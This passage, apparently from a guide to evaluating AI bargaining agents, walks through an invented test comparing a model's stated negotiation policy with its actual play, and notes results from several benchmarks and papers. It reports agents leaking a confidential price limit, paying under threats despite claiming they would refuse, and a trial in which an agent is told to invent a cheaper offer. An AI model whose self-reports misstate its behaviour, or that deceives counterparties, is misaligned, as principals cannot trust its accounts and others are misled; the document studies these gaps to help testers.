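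A model's statements can help a researcher decide what to test. If a model writes that it would refuse a first threat but pay after a second, the researcher knows to try two threats in a row. Developers' documents can help in the same way, as with the two companies' different rules on lying for a principal. These leads are useful even if the statement turns out to be false. They can't reveal situations that neither the model nor its developer has described, so the researcher also needs a list of cases from human negotiators or past disputes.

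A principal has less need to trust a model's promise to follow a policy when a program enforces it. If the payment software rejects anything above $120, for example, the model can't spend more than that. But the software can enforce only what it can check, so it won't stop the model from telling the supplier that $120 is the limit, which was the more common failure in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*. A program could keep the limit out of the model's prompt, but the model would then have to negotiate without knowing how far it can go.

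### A worked test for a bargaining agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to buy parts from the same supplier every month. Each negotiation lasts ten rounds. The agent starts at $80 per part and may go up to $120.

In this invented example, a researcher asks the model for its policy before it plays any games, in 50 separate conversations that use the prompt the company plans to deploy. The questions cover ordinary haggling, requests for confidential information, threats and apologies. Nearly all the answers describe the same policy: concede slowly at first, keep the limit secret, never pay in response to a threat, and trade as before once the supplier apologizes.

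The researcher then turns each claim into a prediction. For ordinary haggling, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) points to functions that Faratin, Sierra and Jennings introduced in 1998, which calculate the next offer from the deadline and the other side's behavior. A simple version that depends only on time gives the buyer's offer in round *t* as

80 + 40 × (*t*/10)^(1/β).

When β is 1, the offer rises in equal steps. When β is 0.5, the agent makes most of its concessions late and offers $90 in round 5. When β is 2, it makes most of them early and offers about $108 in round 5. A model that says it "concedes slowly at first" should therefore have a β below 1.

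The researcher also needs a prediction made without consulting the model. For haggling, this prediction can come from the same formula, with β estimated from other models' negotiations. For the rare situations, it can be other models' most common response to the same script. Like the generic-agent control, this comparison shows whether the model's statement adds anything to general knowledge about AI agents.

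A scripted supplier then creates each situation in 60 negotiations. The threat should come during trading, with the full log in the prompt, rather than as a hypothetical question. The results in the table are invented.

| Scripted situation | Model's stated policy | Prediction from other models | Play in 60 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier lowers its price steadily | Concede slowly at first | Concede slowly at first | As predicted in 57 |
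| Supplier asks for the limit "for our records" | Keep it secret | Reveal it | Kept it secret in 54 |
| Supplier threatens to withhold a delivery | Refuse to pay | Pay | Refused in 32 |
| Supplier withdraws the threat and apologizes | Trade as before | Trade as before | Traded as before in 41 |

The statement helped predict the agent's behavior on the confidential limit, where it was right 54 times and the prediction from other models was right only 6 times. It didn't improve predictions about haggling, because the other models' play led to the same correct prediction. After an apology, both predictions were wrong in almost a third of trials, so the agent forgives less often than predicted.

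The response to threats matters most. The agent refused more often than it paid, so a researcher who judged the statement by the agent's more frequent response would count it as correct. But the agent paid in 28 of 60 trials, or 47 percent, which is above the one-third threshold. With the supplier's gains and losses from the earlier example, each threat earns the supplier an average of $2,000. If the agent never paid, each threat would cost the supplier $5,000.

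That average could still hide an effect of the prompt. If the researcher used three formats of the same instructions, with 20 trials each, the 32 refusals might be split 19, 11 and 2. The company could then choose the format with 19 refusals and test it again with new trials, since the best of three results may be partly luck. If it describes the model as firm, it should specify the prompt.

Researchers should record unreadable replies separately. In *PieArena* (2026), a set of realistic negotiation tests, Claude Opus 4.5 produced output in the required format only 68.3 percent of the time. If the program counted unreadable replies as refusals to pay, such a model would appear firmer than it is.

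The researcher can add a trial in which the company tells the agent to claim a cheaper offer that doesn't exist. Based on Anthropic's document, we would expect Claude to decline, while OpenAI's document doesn't rule out its models complying. The researcher should score direct lies and misdirection separately, since an agent that declines to invent an offer might still hint at one.

The company has to repeat all of this when the model changes, which can happen without the company doing anything. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models. Earlier that year, OpenAI unintentionally lowered one of GPT-5.2's thinking-time settings and restored it weeks later.

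Cooperation rates can differ greatly between generations of a model. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which covers 25 models and 38 games, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 percent in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 percent in GPT-5 Mini. Over three generations of Google's Gemini Flash, it rose from 8.3 to 28.5 to 56.8 percent. The paper warns that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see 33 times as much defection. By its own figures, defection would nearly double, from about 50 to 94 percent, which is still enough to make the old test results useless.

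A new version could give the same answers to the 50 questions but play differently, so repeating only the questions would not be enough. If it again stated that it never pays when threatened, but paid in 50 of 60 trials instead of 28, the supplier's average gain per threat would rise from $2,000 to $7,500.
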